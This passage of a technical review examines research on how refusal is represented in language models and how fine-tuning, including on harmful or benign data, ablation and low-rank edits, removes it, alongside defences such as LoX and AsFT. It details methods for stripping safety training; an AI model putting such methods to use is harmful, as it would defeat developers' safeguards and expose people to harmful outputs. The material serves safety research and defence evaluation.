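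*Skin-Deep* complicates this account slightly. It looks for directions along which activations vary much more in the safety-trained model than in the base model. In five of eight models, the averaged refusal direction was within 20° of the space spanned by the top five such directions, much closer than expected by chance. This search would tend to miss the refusal direction if the base models already expressed it as strongly as the chat models do. The two studies used different models and layers, so both could be right. Besides connecting an existing signal to refusal, safety training may also strengthen it.

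Pretraining also affects refusal in another way. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 75 base models with 1 billion weights each. The models came from 25 collections of pretraining text, with three training runs per collection that used different random seeds. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, and measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

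Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same text, and only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the text also differed. This fits the idea that safety training builds on what a model learned in its particular pretraining run, but the evidence is indirect. Jailbreaks often rely on odd formats and role-play, and pretraining could determine which of these a small model understands without affecting how it refuses.

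Overall, the evidence favours the view that safety training uses a signal that existed before it. The base models that Yu and colleagues studied already refused some harmful requests, which suggests that the signal is partly connected to refusal before safety training.

### Whether harmful fine-tuning erases the direction

Ablation shows that erasing a direction is enough to stop refusal, but not that fine-tuning on harmful examples works by erasing it. Training could also leave the direction intact and change the later layers that respond to it, or make a compliant opening so likely that the model complies despite the refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 243 harmful examples with LoRA. The fine-tuned model's replies were rated safe 8% of the time, compared with 15% after ablation, but they did not examine how fine-tuning had affected the direction.

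Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked this during training. They extracted a refusal cone from the original Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned the model on ten harmful examples, and took five measurements along the way:

- Alignment is the cosine between the activation for a harmful prompt and its projection onto the space the cone spans.
- Projection is the length of that projected part, relative to the original model.
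- Drift is how far the refusal cone has rotated when they extract it again from the fine-tuned model. It is 0 if the new cone spans the same space and 1 if the two are at right angles.
- Interference is the share of the movement caused by training that lies inside the original refusal space.
- The last is the attack success rate.

| Measurement | Start | Checkpoint 400 | Checkpoint 1,000 | Checkpoint 1,000, with penalty |
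|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Projection | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Drift | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Interference | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Attack success | 7% | 23% | 41% | 12% |

Training weakened the refusal signal and rotated the cone, but erased neither. When the model was answering 41% of harmful requests, about two thirds of the original projection remained. The interference was 0.46, compared with about 0.03 for a random movement, assuming a four-dimensional cone in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Training therefore clearly affected the refusal space more than chance would explain, but an interference of 0.46 still puts only about a fifth of the movement, measured by squared length, inside that space.

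These figures apparently come from ReFT, which freezes the weights and learns low-rank edits to the activations. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report the same pattern for LoRA. The starting alignment is also surprisingly high. A cosine of 0.91 means four directions out of 4,096 hold 83% of an activation's squared length, so the extracted space probably contains much more than refusal.

All five measurements change steadily with training, but so would many others unrelated to refusal. The last column is more informative because it reports an intervention. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri penalised movement inside the original refusal space, and attack success rose only to 12%. This suggests that movement in that space causes much of the loss of refusal, at least in this kind of training. Penalising movement in an unrelated space of the same size would show how much of the benefit comes from protecting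 the refusal directions and how much from restricting training in general.

*Skin-Deep* turns the geometry into a forecast. Lee and colleagues wanted to estimate how easily a model would lose its refusals before anyone fine-tuned it, so they computed a fragility score from the unmodified model's activations:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,\bigl(1 - |\cos(v_\ell, r_\ell)|\bigr)$$

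At each layer ℓ, v is the direction along which activations vary most in the safety-trained model relative to the base model, and d is the distance along v between the average harmful and harmless prompts, in standard deviations. The last factor lowers the score when v is close to the averaged refusal direction r. A model scores high if its later layers strongly separate harmful from harmless prompts along a direction other than the refusal direction.

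Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models with LoRA on up to 200 harmless instructions. With the full 200, six of them complied with all 50 harmful test prompts. Gemma 2 9B complied with an average of 68% over three runs. It also had the lowest score among the five models that were safe at the start, but with five models, the lowest score would fall on the most resistant one by chance one time in five. Gemma also complied with every prompt after training on some of the smaller sets. The score is an interesting idea with very little evidence behind it so far, and Lee and colleagues describe the result as an association in a small group, not a calibrated forecast.

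### The training objective matters too

Fine-tuning methods that stop a model from refusing may differ greatly in how efficiently they do it. Zhang and colleagues compared six methods on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using up to 390 harmful questions in 13 categories. The four supervised methods were LoRA, two LoRA variants, and IA3, which only rescales activations. The other two were the preference methods DPO and ORPO, which they used to train the models to prefer the harmful answer over the refusal.

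ORPO removed safety most effectively, and IA3 had little effect. LoRA needed the least data, since 13 examples were enough to make every model except Gemma 2 much less safe. But LoRA also lowered the average score on four general tests from 74.7 to 68.5, while ORPO lowered it only to 73.6.

They then tried to restore safety in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with the same six methods. DPO worked best in most cases, though it lowered Llama's general scores and was less successful against damage done by LoRA. When an attack had failed to weaken Gemma 2, further safety training sometimes made the model less safe. The most effective method for restoring refusals was therefore different from the most effective one for removing them. This doesn't prove that removal and restoration use different mechanisms, because the two kinds of training also used different datasets.

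The existence of a low-rank edit that stops refusal doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Wollschläger and colleagues found directions in Gemma 2 9B whose removal stops refusal, so a rank-one edit to each matrix is enough. LoRA can represent such an edit if it covers the relevant matrices, yet it failed to make the model comply in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Whether a supervised method overcomes the model's resistance evidently depends on the data and training settings. When Asif and Mohammadi Amiri fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B with LoRA on ten harmful examples, attack success reached 68% to 74% on three test sets. A developer who saw only the earlier result could easily conclude that the model was safe from LoRA.

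### What a low-rank reversal shows

A successful rank-one edit puts an upper limit on how many directions an attacker needs to change. It says nothing about how many different directions would have served. A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose that the model refuses when the score s = w·h is above 0.5, where w has length 1 and a harmful request gives s = 1. An attacker adds a rank-one update to the matrix that produces h:

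$$\Delta W = -c\,u v^{\top}, \qquad \Delta s = -c\,(w \cdot u)(v \cdot x)$$

Here x is the matrix's input, v determines which inputs trigger the change, u is the direction in which it moves the output, and c is its size. If u has length 1 and v·x is 1 for harmful requests, c must be at least 0.5 divided by the cosine between w and u for the attack to work. The smallest possible c is 0.5, when u = w. A direction with a cosine of 0.2 also works if c is 2.5, and even a typical random direction in 4,096 dimensions works if its sign is right and c is about 32. Almost every direction can therefore reverse refusal in this model if c is large enough, though an update as large as 32 would probably ruin the model's other abilities.

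In the simple model, one direction clearly requires the smallest update. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found suggest that real models have several directions that require only fairly small updates. That would also explain why Arditi and colleagues' edit could stop most refusals but still leave the model other ways to refuse, as the Llama 2 results with a system prompt indicate.

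We also can't infer the rank of the change made by safety training from the rank of the update that reverses it. Refusal may depend on thousands of neurons that detect different kinds of harm and all feed a signal that passes through a few directions to the output. Blocking those directions would disable refusal even if the detectors remained in place. A defender who prevents changes along one known refusal direction therefore makes the attack only as hard as using the next easiest direction, which nobody can infer from the first.

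## Whether harmful fine-tuning changes the same weights

One can study what fine-tuning on harmful examples does to the weights by comparing the harmful update with the alignment update. This is more direct than measuring the rank of an edit that stops refusal, which reveals little about the harmful update. If an attack works by undoing safety training, the harmful update should point roughly opposite to the alignment update, or at least cancel its most important part. Three studies have made such comparisons, and their conclusions seem incompatible, in large part because they measured similarity differently. One concluded that fine-tuning erodes the main part of the alignment update. Another found the two updates nearly unrelated. The third found that harmful updates have more in common with updates from mathematics training than with alignment updates.

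### Six ranks of the alignment update

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, gave the base version of Llama 2 7B safety training with DPO. They used singular value decomposition to split the resulting change in each weight matrix into components, then added only the largest components back to the base model. With six components per matrix, the model was as safe on 100 harmful requests as with the whole change. Three were enough for a Llama model with less safety training and for two Mistral models.

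Six pieces is very few for matrices whose rank can be as high as 4,096, and even the top ten hold only about 15% of the update's energy. But the test was lenient. It counted a reply as a successful attack only if the judge gave it the worst of five scores, so evasive or garbled replies counted as safe.

Perin and colleagues call the space spanned by the top pieces' output directions the safety subspace. To see what fine-tuning does to it, they measured the share of the total change from the base model that lies in this subspace, before and after fine-tuning:

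$$R_{\text{before}} = \frac{\lVert P_k\,\Delta_{\text{align}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{align}} \rVert}, \qquad R_{\text{after}} = \frac{\lVert P_k(\Delta_{\text{align}} + \Delta_{\text{ft}}) \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{align}} + \Delta_{\text{ft}} \rVert}$$

Here P keeps only the part of a matrix's output that lies along the top k directions, and Δ_ft is the fine-tuning update. They safety-trained four copies of the model on 22,500 to 65,600 examples, then fine-tuned each copy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In the copy with the least safety training, the share in the top ten ranks fell from 0.43 to 0.17, and attack success rose from 0% to 53%. In the copy with the most safety training, the share fell from 0.39 to 0.22, and attack success rose to 15%. They concluded that fine-tuning erodes the safety subspace.

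However, the share would fall even if fine-tuning changed nothing in the subspace. Suppose the alignment update has length 5 and the part in the subspace has length 4, so the share is 0.80. Fine-tuning then adds a change of length 5 that has no component in the subspace and is at right angles to the alignment update. The part in the subspace still has length 4, but the total change now has length 7.07, so the share falls to 4/7.07, or 0.57.

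The published figures look very much like this case. A change that has nothing to do with alignment would put a fraction k/d of its squared length into the subspace, where d is the number of outputs of the matrix. If it is ρ times as long as the alignment update, the expected share is

$$R_{\text{after}}^2 \approx \frac{R_{\text{before}}^2 + \rho^2\, k/d}{1 + \rho^2}$$

Five of the seven matrices in each layer of Llama 2 7B have 4,096 outputs and the other two have 11,008, so k/d averages about k/5,000 across the seven. One can choose ρ to match the measured share at ten ranks, then use it to predict the share at other ranks.

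| Share of the total change | 10 ranks | 100 ranks | 500 ranks | 2,000 ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 safety examples, before fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| After, measured | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| After, predicted for an unrelated change | matched | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 65,600 safety examples, before fine-tuning | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| After, measured | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
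| After, predicted for an unrelated change | matched | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The predictions are all within about 0.02 of the measurements. They require the fine-tuning update to be 2.4 times as long as the alignment update in the first model and 1.5 times as long in the second. These ratios are plausible because the mathematics training used a learning rate ten times as high. The calculation is rough, and a small change that cancelled part of the alignment update would hardly affect these numbers. But the falling share is not evidence that this happened.

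Perin and colleagues also report, from a comparison of only four models, that the models that kept more of the share lost less safety. Differences in the amount of safety training could explain this. More safety training presumably makes the alignment update larger, so the same mathematics training dilutes it less, and probably also makes refusal more robust.

### Making the alignment update larger

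Perin and colleagues used this idea to build LoX, a defence that enlarges the top ranks of the alignment update before anyone fine-tunes the model. In the main experiment, LoX scaled the top six ranks to 2.25 times their trained size. The table shows attack success after fine-tuning for the model with the most safety training.

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
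| 10 obedience examples (average of three runs) | 84% | 42% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% |

The runs behind the average for the obedience examples varied widely, at 12%, 38% and 77%. In the Llama model with the least safety training, LoX raised the obedience attack's success rate from 69% to 81%. In the two Mistral models, it barely helped against Alpaca. Even before any fine-tuning, LoX lowered the strongest model's judged helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale and reduced some of its refusals to the single word "No".

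LoX helps in many of these tests, but its success does not show that fine-tuning works by attacking the top ranks. A stronger refusal signal takes a larger weight change to overcome, whichever weights the attack changes. In the earlier three-weight model, safety training changed only w₂, from 0 to 1. Enlarging that change by the same factor of 2.25 raises the refusal score for harmful requests from 1 to 2.25 and the length of the shortest attack from 0.31 to 0.70. Yet only 2% of the new attack, by squared length, is in w₂, and about 80% is in w₁, which neither safety training nor the defence changed.

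Perin and colleagues give a similar explanation. They plotted attack success for models near the aligned one and found that the aligned model sat in a narrow region of low attack success, which ordinary fine-tuning could easily push it out of. LoX moved the model to a flatter area, further from the edge.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues introduced this way of mapping safety in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). They moved the weights of chat models by various distances in random directions and measured how often attacks succeeded at each point. The models stayed about as safe as before up to a certain distance, then abruptly became unsafe. Peng and colleagues call the safe region the safety basin.

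They also proposed a score, VISAGE, that averages how far attack success stays below its maximum at the sampled points. The unmodified Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B each answered between 0.19% and 2.5% of 520 harmful requests, so an ordinary test barely separates them. VISAGE is meant to show which would lose more safety in fine-tuning.

A wide basin can still have a short way out that random steps are unlikely to find. In a space with n dimensions, a random step of length L typically moves only L/√n along any particular direction. For a model with 7 billion weights, √n is about 84,000. If moving a distance of 1 in one direction leaves the basin, a random step would typically have to be about 84,000 times longer to move as far in that direction. Fine-tuning can find such a direction because it follows the slope of the loss.

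### Updates at right angles

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the basin is equally wide in every direction. They took the difference between the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B as the alignment direction. They fine-tuned the model on 10 to 500 harmful examples and computed the cosine between each harmful update and the alignment direction. The cosine averaged 0.00063 and hardly depended on the number of examples.

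For comparison, Yang and colleagues report a cosine of 0.0085 between the alignment direction and random directions. The cosine for harmful updates was less than a tenth of that, so they concluded that these updates are much closer to perpendicular to the alignment direction than chance would make them, which would mean that the direction has a special role in safety.

The random figure is far too high for objects of this size. Two random vectors with n entries have an average absolute cosine of

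$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

For a single matrix with 4,096 rows and columns this is about 0.0002, and for all the weights of a 7B model it is about 0.00001. The baseline of 0.0085 fits vectors with about 8,800 entries. Single rows and columns of Llama 2 7B's matrices have 4,096 or 11,008 entries, so the baseline may be an average over rows or columns instead of a comparison of whole matrices. The reported spread also suggests this. It is only 0.3% of the average, while the spread of individual random cosines is about three quarters of their average, so each figure must combine tens of thousands of separate cosines. For the random directions in the paper's plots, Yang and colleagues rescaled Gaussian samples to match the size of each layer, but rescaling a whole matrix doesn't change its cosine with another.

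If the cosine of 0.00063 for harmful updates was computed over whole matrices, the right baseline is about 0.0002, and the updates were slightly more similar to the alignment direction than chance. If both that cosine and the random baseline were computed over rows or columns, a value this low probably means that positive and negative cosines cancelled out. Neither case shows that harmful updates avoid the alignment direction. An update from harmless training would be a more useful comparison than a random one.

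Harmful fine-tuning does not mostly move the weights back along the alignment update. The cosine between the two updates is only 0.00063, so the part along the alignment direction makes up less than a millionth of the harmful update's squared length.

Even so, such an update could reverse everything that safety training did for refusal. Suppose that the alignment update has length 100, mostly from learning the chat format and other skills, and that the part responsible for refusal has length 1. An attack cancels that part completely and also moves the weights by 10 in unrelated directions. The cosine between the two updates is

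$$\frac{-1}{100 \times \sqrt{1^2 + 10^2}} \approx -0.001$$

A whole-model cosine this small therefore can't distinguish an attack that bypasses refusal from one that removes it.

### How narrow the basin is

Yang and colleagues also measured how far they could move the weights in each direction before the model became unsafe.

| Direction | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment direction | 0.129 | 0.659 | 0.307 |
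| Harmful direction | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

The model could move 13 to 67 times farther along the alignment direction than at right angles to it before becoming unsafe. The paper describes this safe region as a "narrow safety basin".

The contrast is real, but it partly reflects the choice of directions compared. The harmful direction comes from training designed to stop refusals, so one would expect it to leave the basin within a short distance. Almost every random direction is also perpendicular to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found that models could move far in random directions and stay safe. The table therefore shows only that one perpendicular direction is dangerous. The measure also takes the greatest safe distance on either side of the model, so it would miss a nearby edge on the side towards the base model.

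The AsFT defence adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta_{\perp} \rVert^2$$

Here Δ_⊥ is the fine-tuning update minus its part along the alignment direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the standard test, Llama 2 7B learned to classify news stories from 1,000 examples, 10% of which were harmful. The penalty lowered the share of unsafe replies from 17.6% to 4.0% and left accuracy unchanged at 84.3%. When 60% of the examples were harmful, it lowered the share from 64.4% to 22.0%. On a mathematics task, two of the paper's tables give different rates of unsafe replies with the penalty (14.4% and 3.2%), but both are far below the 56% without it. The method requires control over the training, so it suits a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, but it cannot protect weights that anyone can download.

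It is less clear whether the alignment direction contributes anything to this. If the direction is a single vector, hardly any of a harmful update lies along it, so penalising the rest is nearly the same as penalising the whole update. The paper's formula for the projection instead uses the full matrix of alignment changes to each weight matrix, and keeps every output that this matrix of changes can produce. If it is square and has full rank, it can produce every possible output, so nothing is left to penalise. The penalty had a strong effect, so the experiments presumably did not apply the formula literally.

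Yang and colleagues tested the choice of direction by penalising movement along the alignment direction instead, and unsafe replies stayed frequent. But this would also happen if the new penalty restricted almost no movement and the original penalty restricted almost all of it. A fairer test would penalise the total size of the update, regardless of direction. Lisa, one of the rival defences in the study, does limit how far the weights move, and it left 16.8% of replies unsafe in the standard test. But it also switches between two kinds of training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

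Yang and colleagues also tested a more informative variant, for developers without access to the base model, which uses harmful data to estimate a harmful direction and then discourages movement along it. Across five dataset sizes, this variant reduced the average rate of unsafe replies from 14.8% without a defence to 9.0%. With 20% harmful examples, it reduced the rate from 46.8% to 26.0%. The benefit was smaller than with the main method, but it suggests that harmful updates from separate training runs have something in common.

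### Where the energy goes and what it does

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, directly measured how much of the fine-tuning update lies in the main directions of the alignment update, which the shares in the LoX study could not show. They fine-tuned the aligned versions of five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 7 billion weights each, on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples.

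For both harmful and mathematics fine-tuning, the share of the update's energy in the top alignment directions grew in proportion to the number of directions counted, as it did for random directions. So neither kind of update was concentrated in the top alignment directions or unusually absent from them, which agrees with the recalculated LoX shares.

To test what this part of the update does, Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part within the chosen directions and added it to the aligned model. The table gives results for a quarter of the directions, either the top ones from the alignment update or random ones. The harm score is a judge's average rating on a scale from 1 to 5, and accuracy is measured on GSM8K.

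| Model | Harm: aligned → fully fine-tuned | Harm: top / random quarter | Accuracy: aligned → fully fine-tuned | Accuracy: top / random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 / 3.05 | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 / 1.65 | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 / 1.50 | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 / 1.40 | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.75 |
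| Llama 2 7B | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 / 1.91 | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 / 0.23 |

The same amount of energy had more effect in the top alignment directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strengthen useful and harmful behaviour alike, so they reflect the model's general sensitivity to change rather than safety.

That describes the two smallest models well. In the three larger ones, the top directions made a bigger difference to harm than to mathematics. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the top quarter produced 36% of the full increase in harm, compared with 10% for a random quarter. For mathematics, the figures were 40% and 30%. This could mean the main alignment directions matter somewhat more for safety than for other skills, but the measurements are noisy. Keeping 99% of the directions in Llama 2 7B gave a harm score of 3.15, well below the full update's 3.41. When Ponkshe and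 colleagues trained the same model on a mixture of harmful and mathematics data, the advantage of the top quarter disappeared.

They also used the mixed data, 20% of it harmful, for the opposite test, removing the part of the update in the top alignment directions and keeping the rest. Harm fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but mathematics accuracy fell faster. An attack evidently doesn't depend on those directions much more than on others, and deleting them is a poor way to clean a contaminated update. This weakens the case for defences that use the alignment update to filter fine-tuning, such as Safe LoRA. In the two models they checked, general knowledge scores stayed stable and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts, so the results were not a side effect of general damage or excessive refusal.

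### Measuring the overlap between subspaces

The top alignment directions might simply be the wrong place to look for safety. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main directions of the updates with each other. For each update, they took the smallest set of output directions that holds a chosen share of its energy. If Q₁ and Q₂ are matrices whose columns are these directions, with k₁ and k₂ columns, the overlap is

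$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top} Q_2 \rVert^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}, \qquad \text{expected by chance} = \frac{\max(k_1, k_2)}{d}$$

The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. In three dimensions, suppose one subspace contains the first and second axes, and the other contains the first axis and the diagonal halfway between the second and third. The shared axis contributes 1 and the diagonal contributes 0.5, so the overlap is 1.5/2, or 0.75. An overlap means little unless it is compared with the average for random subspaces of the same dimensions. Two random planes in three dimensions would average 0.67, so 0.75 is only slightly above the baseline.

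In the aligned models, every pair of updates overlapped more than would be expected by chance. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most, and the alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair at any layer. Ponkshe and colleagues also made safety-tuned models by training base models on safe answers. In those models, the useful and safety updates overlapped most. The researchers argue that if a distinct safety subspace existed, it should appear in the directions shared by safety training and harmful training, since both affect safety.

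The useful and harmful updates may have been more similar to each other simply because they started from the same aligned weights and used the same training method, while the alignment update came from a developer's much longer training sequence. This can't explain the results for the safety-tuned models, where one team made all three updates, but those models weren't very safe. The two with published scores had average harm ratings of 3.41 and 3.54 out of 5, compared with 4.13 and 4.27 for their base models. A further test on a small Llama model, safety-trained with DPO, gave the same pattern as the aligned models.

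The measure would also miss a small safety subspace. Suppose two updates each have 500 main directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, where five of these directions are identical in both and the rest are unrelated. The overlap would be about 0.130, compared with 0.122 by chance, even though the five shared directions could be decisive for refusal. Restricting the comparison to the directions with the most energy helps only if the safety directions are among them.

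The same limitation applies to the study's comparison of activations. Ponkshe and colleagues ran mathematics problems and two sets of harmful prompts through the models and found that the activations for the two harmful sets sometimes overlapped at least as much with those for mathematics as with each other. This doesn't conflict with the refusal directions that Arditi and colleagues found, since a single direction would hardly affect the overlap. Ponkshe and colleagues agree that such directions can control refusal in a given model, but they reject the stronger claim that a stable subspace carries only safety. Their evidence against that claim is good for the particular subspaces they tested.

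### One reversal, three measurements

A tiny example shows how the three studies could all have measured correctly and still seemed to disagree. Suppose that a harmful request reaches a matrix as (1, 1), and that the model refuses when the first number of the output is high enough. Safety training and a later attack make these updates:

$$\Delta_{\text{align}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{harm}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

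For the harmful request, the alignment update adds (1, 0) to the output and the harmful update adds (−1, 0), so the attack exactly cancels what safety training added. Yet the two updates change different entries, so their cosine is 0, which would suggest that they are unrelated. Their subspace overlap is 1 because both write only to the first output, and identical updates would get the same score. The share that Perin and colleagues used stays at 1 after the attack, so it doesn't reflect the loss.

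Changing the −1 to 1 makes the second update double the refusal signal instead of cancelling it, but all three measurements stay the same. The cosine doesn't reflect the effect because it compares the updates entry by entry and doesn't account for which inputs the model receives. The share and the overlap depend only on the output directions, not on whether the second update pushes the output up or down along them.

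To tell whether harmful fine-tuning cancels or reinforces the safety update, researchers would need to multiply both updates by the activations that harmful requests produce and compare the results. This comparison would still cover only one matrix at a time, because fine-tuning also changes the activations that reach later layers.

Despite these problems, the studies show that harmful fine-tuning does not noticeably move the weights back towards the base model and does not concentrate on the directions that alignment changed most. They do not show whether a small part of the harmful update, too small for these measures to detect, cancels the part of the alignment update that matters for refusal.

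Harmful fine-tuning has a more visible effect on activations, where it weakened the refusal signal that Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tracked. They used a different model and mostly a different kind of fine-tuning, so the comparison is loose, but the results are consistent. Weight changes that look unrelated to the alignment update can still weaken the signal that refusal depends on. So a developer can't use the weights that safety training changed most to predict which weights an attack will change.

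## Why fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens safety

Harmful examples at least train a model to stop refusing. Mathematics problems and everyday instructions do not, yet training on them can weaken refusal too. This is puzzling if refusal depends on a few directions among billions of weights, because an update made for an unrelated purpose should almost always miss them. The argument has three premises:

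- Refusal is sensitive to only a few directions in weight space.
- Harmless data has nothing to do with those directions, so the update it produces is like a random one.
- An update that misses the directions at the start of training goes on missing them.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* how much of a random weight update should fall within a fixed set of directions. For d directions in a model with n weights, the share of the update's squared length is d/n on average. With 1,000 directions and 7 billion weights, that is one part in seven million.

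Since harmless training does weaken refusal, at least one premise must be false. Springer and colleagues argue that an update that misses the directions at first need not keep missing them. Other researchers argue that the update does not resemble a random one. The directions may also not be few. Springer and colleagues cite the pruning experiments on Llama 2-Chat as evidence that they are, but many of the weights that refusal needed in those experiments were also used for ordinary answers. Training on ordinary answers would presumably change some of those shared weights, which may partly explain why it weakens refusal.

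### How much refusal harmless data removes

The effect varies widely. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models and had a judge score their replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Each table cell gives the average scores after LoRA and after full fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 / 2.15 | 1.10 / 1.77 |
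| 100 everyday instructions | 2.68 / 2.92 | 1.31 / 1.76 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 / 3.42 | 1.10 / 1.38 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.55 / 3.98 | 4.89 / 4.51 |

The paper states that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but two of the LoRA runs on Llama didn't make it more harmful. Mathematics was the most damaging harmless dataset for Qwen and the least damaging for Llama, so the data alone can't explain the result.

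The training method matters at least as much. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 everyday instructions. Full fine-tuning raised attack success from 6.2% to 75.4%, while it was 2.4% after LoRA. Full fine-tuning also lowered the MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0, so some of the lost refusals may reflect general damage to the model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, though, attack success rose from 7.3% to 63.6% while MMLU fell by less than five points. With 5,000 instructions, even LoRA raised Llama's attack success to 44.8%.

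*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that the harm depends on the learning rate and that a lower rate could reduce it. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless data weakens refusal when it trains a model not to refuse, while ordinary harmless data had comparatively little effect. A theory that predicts an inevitable loss of safety therefore has to explain why the loss is sometimes close to zero.

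### How curvature could bend the path

Springer and colleagues start from the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a small change to the weights alters a model's answers:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}\right], \qquad \text{safety loss} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

Here x is a request from the safety data, y is an answer the model might give, and π is the probability of that answer. Safety loss is the average drop in the log-probability of the ideal answers. The eigenvalues of F are the curvatures in different directions. If the curvature is 100 along one weight and 0 along another, moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the safety loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, while moving the second doesn't change it.

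The theory applies when three conditions hold:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** Nearly all the curvature lies in a few directions, and it is high in each of them.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in those directions when training starts.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions.

The coupling appears in the second term of the path that the weights follow:

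$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g + \dots$$

where t is training time, g is the initial gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The first term misses the sensitive directions, but Hg may not.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Let a be a weight that helps with mathematics and b one that refusal is sensitive to, both starting at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss be −a + ab. The gradient is (−1 + b, a), which is (−1, 0) at the start, so training initially raises a and leaves b alone. But once a has grown to about t, the loss also slopes in the direction of b, and b falls to about −t²/2. If the curvature along b is 100, then

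$$\text{safety loss} \approx \tfrac12 \times 100 \times \left(\frac{t^2}{2}\right)^2 = 12.5\,t^4$$

The loss is 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time makes it 16 times as large. If the gradient had pointed partly along b from the start, b would have moved in proportion to t and the loss would have grown with t², so doubling the time would have made it four times as large. Growth with t⁴ would explain why a model can seem unaffected early in training and then lose its refusals quickly.

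### The assumptions behind the quartic law

The 16-fold increase applies only after training has run long enough for the t² term to outweigh any small initial component in the sensitive directions, and before higher-order terms matter. The law also describes log-probabilities rather than attack success rates, and a 10% success rate couldn't rise 16-fold. Because the theorem gives only a lower bound on the loss, the actual loss could stay above that bound and grow at a different rate.

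The published proof has a gap even within that period. It bounds the safety loss from below by a term that grows as t⁴ minus an error that may grow as t³. For small t, the error can be much larger than the t⁴ term (at t = 0.01, t³ is 100 times t⁴), so the proof as written doesn't guarantee any loss. A more careful treatment of the error might fix this, and the two-weight example shows that quartic growth can occur.

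The sensitive directions can also rotate during training. Springer and colleagues describe this rotation as a minor correction, but their bound on it grows as t², as fast as the drift. Their conclusion holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

The main theorem also assumes that the aligned model already gives ideal answers to safety requests, so any movement in a sensitive direction must make it worse. Real models don't refuse perfectly, so the same drift could instead strengthen refusal. An appendix uses a weaker assumption, but it still requires that movement in the sensitive directions reduces safety.

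The most important assumption is the coupling. Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable", but the theorem derives that loss from the coupling and doesn't show that harmless training produces the coupling. They didn't measure the coupling and say that doing so would take too much computation, though it may be more practical than they suggest. A researcher can estimate Hg by computing the gradient, taking a tiny step along it, computing the gradient again and dividing the difference by the size of the step. This requires only two gradients on the same data, so there is no need to compute the whole matrix H.

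### What the curvature measurements show

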